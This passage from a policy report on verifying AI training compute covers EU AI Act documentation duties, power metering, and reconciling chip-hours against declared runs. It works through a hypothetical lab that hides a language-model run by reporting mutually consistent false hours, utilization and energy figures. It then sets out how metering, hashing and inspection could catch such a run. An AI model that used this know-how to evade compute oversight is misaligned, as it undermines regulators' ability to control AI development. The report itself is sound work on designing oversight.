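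If the invented laboratory had rented its 2,000 A100s for six weeks, the rental company's bill would show about 2 million chip-hours. A checker could use it to confirm the total without the laboratory's help, but not to learn how the laboratory divided the hours between a protein model and anything else. There is no such bill if a laboratory owns its data hall, and if it rents from several companies, no single company's records cover all of its use.

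A cloud billing record is much weaker evidence when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group. It is then effectively another of the developer's own records, and a verifier should give it no more weight than a training log.

Most data centres are outside Europe, so a European regulator often can't compel the company that holds the records to hand them over. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for data to prove they complied. This could help honest developers, but a dishonest one can choose not to ask. Under an international agreement, each government could require its own cloud companies to report. That would work against a rogue company but not against a government that supported the hidden run, so the verifier needs its own meters.

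### What European law requires

The EU AI Act already requires some developers to record figures a verifier would want. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The documentation includes training compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption, according to Annex XI of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). Erben and colleagues add that it covers the design of the model and of its training process. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP.

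The energy figure may not be independent of the compute figure, because Annex XI lets a provider that doesn't know its energy use base the figure on compute, as Noor's developers appear to have done.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these duties. A provider may estimate compute from the hardware or from the model's architecture, using the same two formulas as a verifier. The Commission asks for an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 per cent, and for a record of the method, assumptions and uncertainties. For the laboratory's declared run, a 30 per cent error would be 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 14 times the lower threshold in the MIRI draft.

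The guidelines also define training compute more narrowly than a balance of chip-hours must:

| Computation | Counted toward the 10^25 threshold? | Needed in the balance? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the final model | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, discarded samples included | Yes | Yes, if it ran on the metered chips |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | Yes |
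| Evaluations | No | Yes |
| Training teacher or reward models | No | Yes, if it ran on the metered chips |
| Recomputation | No | Yes, if the verifier estimates executed operations |

A provider could follow the guidelines and still leave most of its chip-hours out of the reported figure. The Commission is stricter on synthetic data than Erben and colleagues, who would exclude the generation of reusable data.

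The protein model probably falls outside these duties. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Its examples of out-of-scope models include one trained with 10^24 FLOP only to model weather or physical systems, and a model that only predicts protein properties seems similar. The hidden 42-billion-parameter language model would meet the test. But the Act's definition excludes models used for research before they reach the market, so an operator that kept the model to itself might not have to document it.

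The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, some requests concerned safety and security, and the others concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq does not list training compute among the subjects.

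### When all the figures agree and are false

Erben and colleagues would also compare the hardware and parameter figures with a third estimate, based on the chip-hours implied by energy use. Each additional estimate makes a careless lie harder to sustain, but they accept that no such comparison can detect fraud if the provider supplies all the numbers.

Suppose the laboratory used the 472,000 unexplained hours to train a language model, and no outsider has a meter on its chips. It reports only the other 1.53 million hours and declares 40 per cent utilization for the protein model, so that the hardware estimate matches the parameter estimate of 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. It then multiplies the reported hours by 400 watts and declares 611 megawatt-hours of energy use. All three figures agree because the laboratory calculated them from the same false total.

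At the same assumed 400 watts, the chips actually used 800 megawatt-hours. A bill or meter that the laboratory doesn't control could reveal the missing 189 megawatt-hours, so one accurate outside figure is more useful here than several more estimates from the operator.

Employees are another outside source. The AI Office runs an anonymous reporting tool for people who work with model providers (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for many kinds of agreement. An engineer who knows about a hidden run can reveal it even if the declared and measured figures match, though speaking up may be much more dangerous when the employer is a government.

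### The order of a check

The procedure below combines several published proposals. The last column lists the parts that are inference.

| Step | Published basis | Inferred additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declaration and committed records | Erben and colleagues list what a provider knows before a run; Shavit proposes hashes | Hashing the plan for sweeps; a starting number from the verifier |
| 2. Metering during the run | Baker and colleagues propose protected power meters | Separate chips for the exempt project; weekly comparison with training steps |
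| 3. Reconciliation | Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, describe the accounting | Closing the ledger before the operator sees the readings |
| 4. Questions about a gap | Erben and colleagues suggest asking for the inputs to each estimate | The order of the questions |
| 5. Re-execution or inspection | Shavit, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart | Choosing some segments from suspicious weeks |

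Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify the EU when they commit chips to a training run, at most two weeks before it starts. By then a developer knows its cluster specifications, expected utilization, dataset size, timetable, and the shortest and longest likely duration. Two weeks is short notice for an agreement that requires prior approval, so an exempt laboratory could file an outline when it designs the model, one to three months before the run, and file the final figures later.

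The expected utilization is the most useful number to record in advance, because otherwise the laboratory can wait for the meter total and then claim whatever utilization accounts for it. At 40 per cent utilization, the protein model should take 22 days on 2,000 chips. If the laboratory predicts 21 per cent and six weeks, the verifier can time the code and ask why it is so slow before any chip-hours are unaccounted for.

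The operator also hands over hashes of its code, settings, data order and planned sweeps. A hash of a bare number such as "20 billion" is easy to reverse by trying likely values, so the operator should first add a long random string to each file. On the first day, the verifier could supply a separate random number, which the program would use to generate the model's initial parameters. The laboratory then couldn't pass off a model trained a year earlier as new, although it could still train the model on other chips.

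During the run, the verifier's meters record active hours and energy, while the operator submits the hash of each checkpoint as the program saves it. Each week, the verifier compares the hours and energy with the number of steps completed. If the hours rise and the steps don't, the verifier can ask the operator why while people still remember what happened.

The exempt project should have its own chips. Erben and colleagues note that hardware monitoring can't separate two programs that share a chip, though dividing the work between separate machines may slow communication. The verifier could send timed tasks to chips that the laboratory lists as idle, which wouldn't interrupt the declared run.

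After the run, the operator closes its ledger of trials before the verifier reveals its readings, so the operator can't adjust the entries to match the exact total. This helps only a little, because the laboratory will have its own estimate of the hours. The verifier then subtracts the declared work from the measured total and compares the remainder with the alarm level agreed in advance.

The verifier should first ask about honest mistakes, such as whether the laboratory omitted a training stage, used longer sequences than it declared or logged reserved hours as active ones. A good answer refers to records that the laboratory committed to earlier. Suppose the laboratory says that its utilization was actually 28 per cent, which would account for every metered hour when combined with the listed restarts and sweeps. The verifier can then compare this figure with the prediction and time the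 code again.

The model's performance offers a further check. Larger training runs tend to produce predictably lower error, so Erben and colleagues suggest estimating compute from performance. The laboratory's own scaling experiments could show roughly what error to expect after four epochs. The estimate would be rough, because a poor training recipe also raises the error. The agreement should also set a deadline for replies, since the chips keep running while the two sides correspond.

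If the gap remains, the verifier repeats segments of the declared run, some chosen at random and some from weeks when hours and steps didn't match. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order" and think most verification methods need years of research. They also argue that more physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could count the chips, trace the cables, examine the storage and interview engineers separately.

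If an inspection leaves some hours unexplained, the agreement could require deducting them from the laboratory's next allowance. This would limit repeated cheating without treating a poor record as proof of a violation.

### What the operator has to reveal

Each step exposes information that a laboratory may want to keep secret. To calculate the declared work, the verifier needs the architecture and dataset size, which Erben and colleagues consider more sensitive than hardware use.

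Inspectors could request the records in stages. The laboratory would first disclose its chip-hours and the total operations it claims, and provide the parameter and token counts only as hashes. A small computer that both sides had inspected could open the hashed files, recalculate the total from the counts and report whether it matched the claim. Inspectors would see the architecture only if the gap between declared and measured compute exceeded the alarm level, so they would have less chance to notice an implausible design early.

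Disclosing totals can also reveal sensitive information, such as the size of the dataset. Anyone who knows that the protein model took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP and has 20 billion parameters can divide the compute by six times the parameter count and find that the model processed 4 trillion tokens.

A detailed power trace gives away more. The training detector described earlier needs at least two readings a second, and such readings can also show how long each step takes. If an outsider sees steps of 0.96 seconds on 2,000 A100s and guesses 40 per cent utilization, then

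$$N \times \text{tokens per step} = \frac{2{,}000 \times (3.12 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4 \times 0.96}{6} \approx 4 \times 10^{16}$$

With 2 million tokens per step, that gives 20 billion parameters. The trace may also show when the program saves checkpoints, how often it crashes and when the laboratory abandons an experiment. Monfared and colleagues say that monitoring must avoid leaking model designs and training data. For power meters, this means limiting what data leaves the site. A sealed meter could analyse the trace on site and send out only hours, energy and alarms, while the full recording stays in a safe that neither side can open alone.

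Trade secrets are easier to protect by law within one jurisdiction. The AI Act requires the European Commission to protect trade secrets it obtains through enforcement, and a company can take the Commission to court. A laboratory inspected by a rival government has no comparable court to turn to. A protein project that uses public data and plans to publish its design may lose little from disclosure, but a commercial laboratory with an unpublished method might decide that the exemption isn't worth the disclosure.
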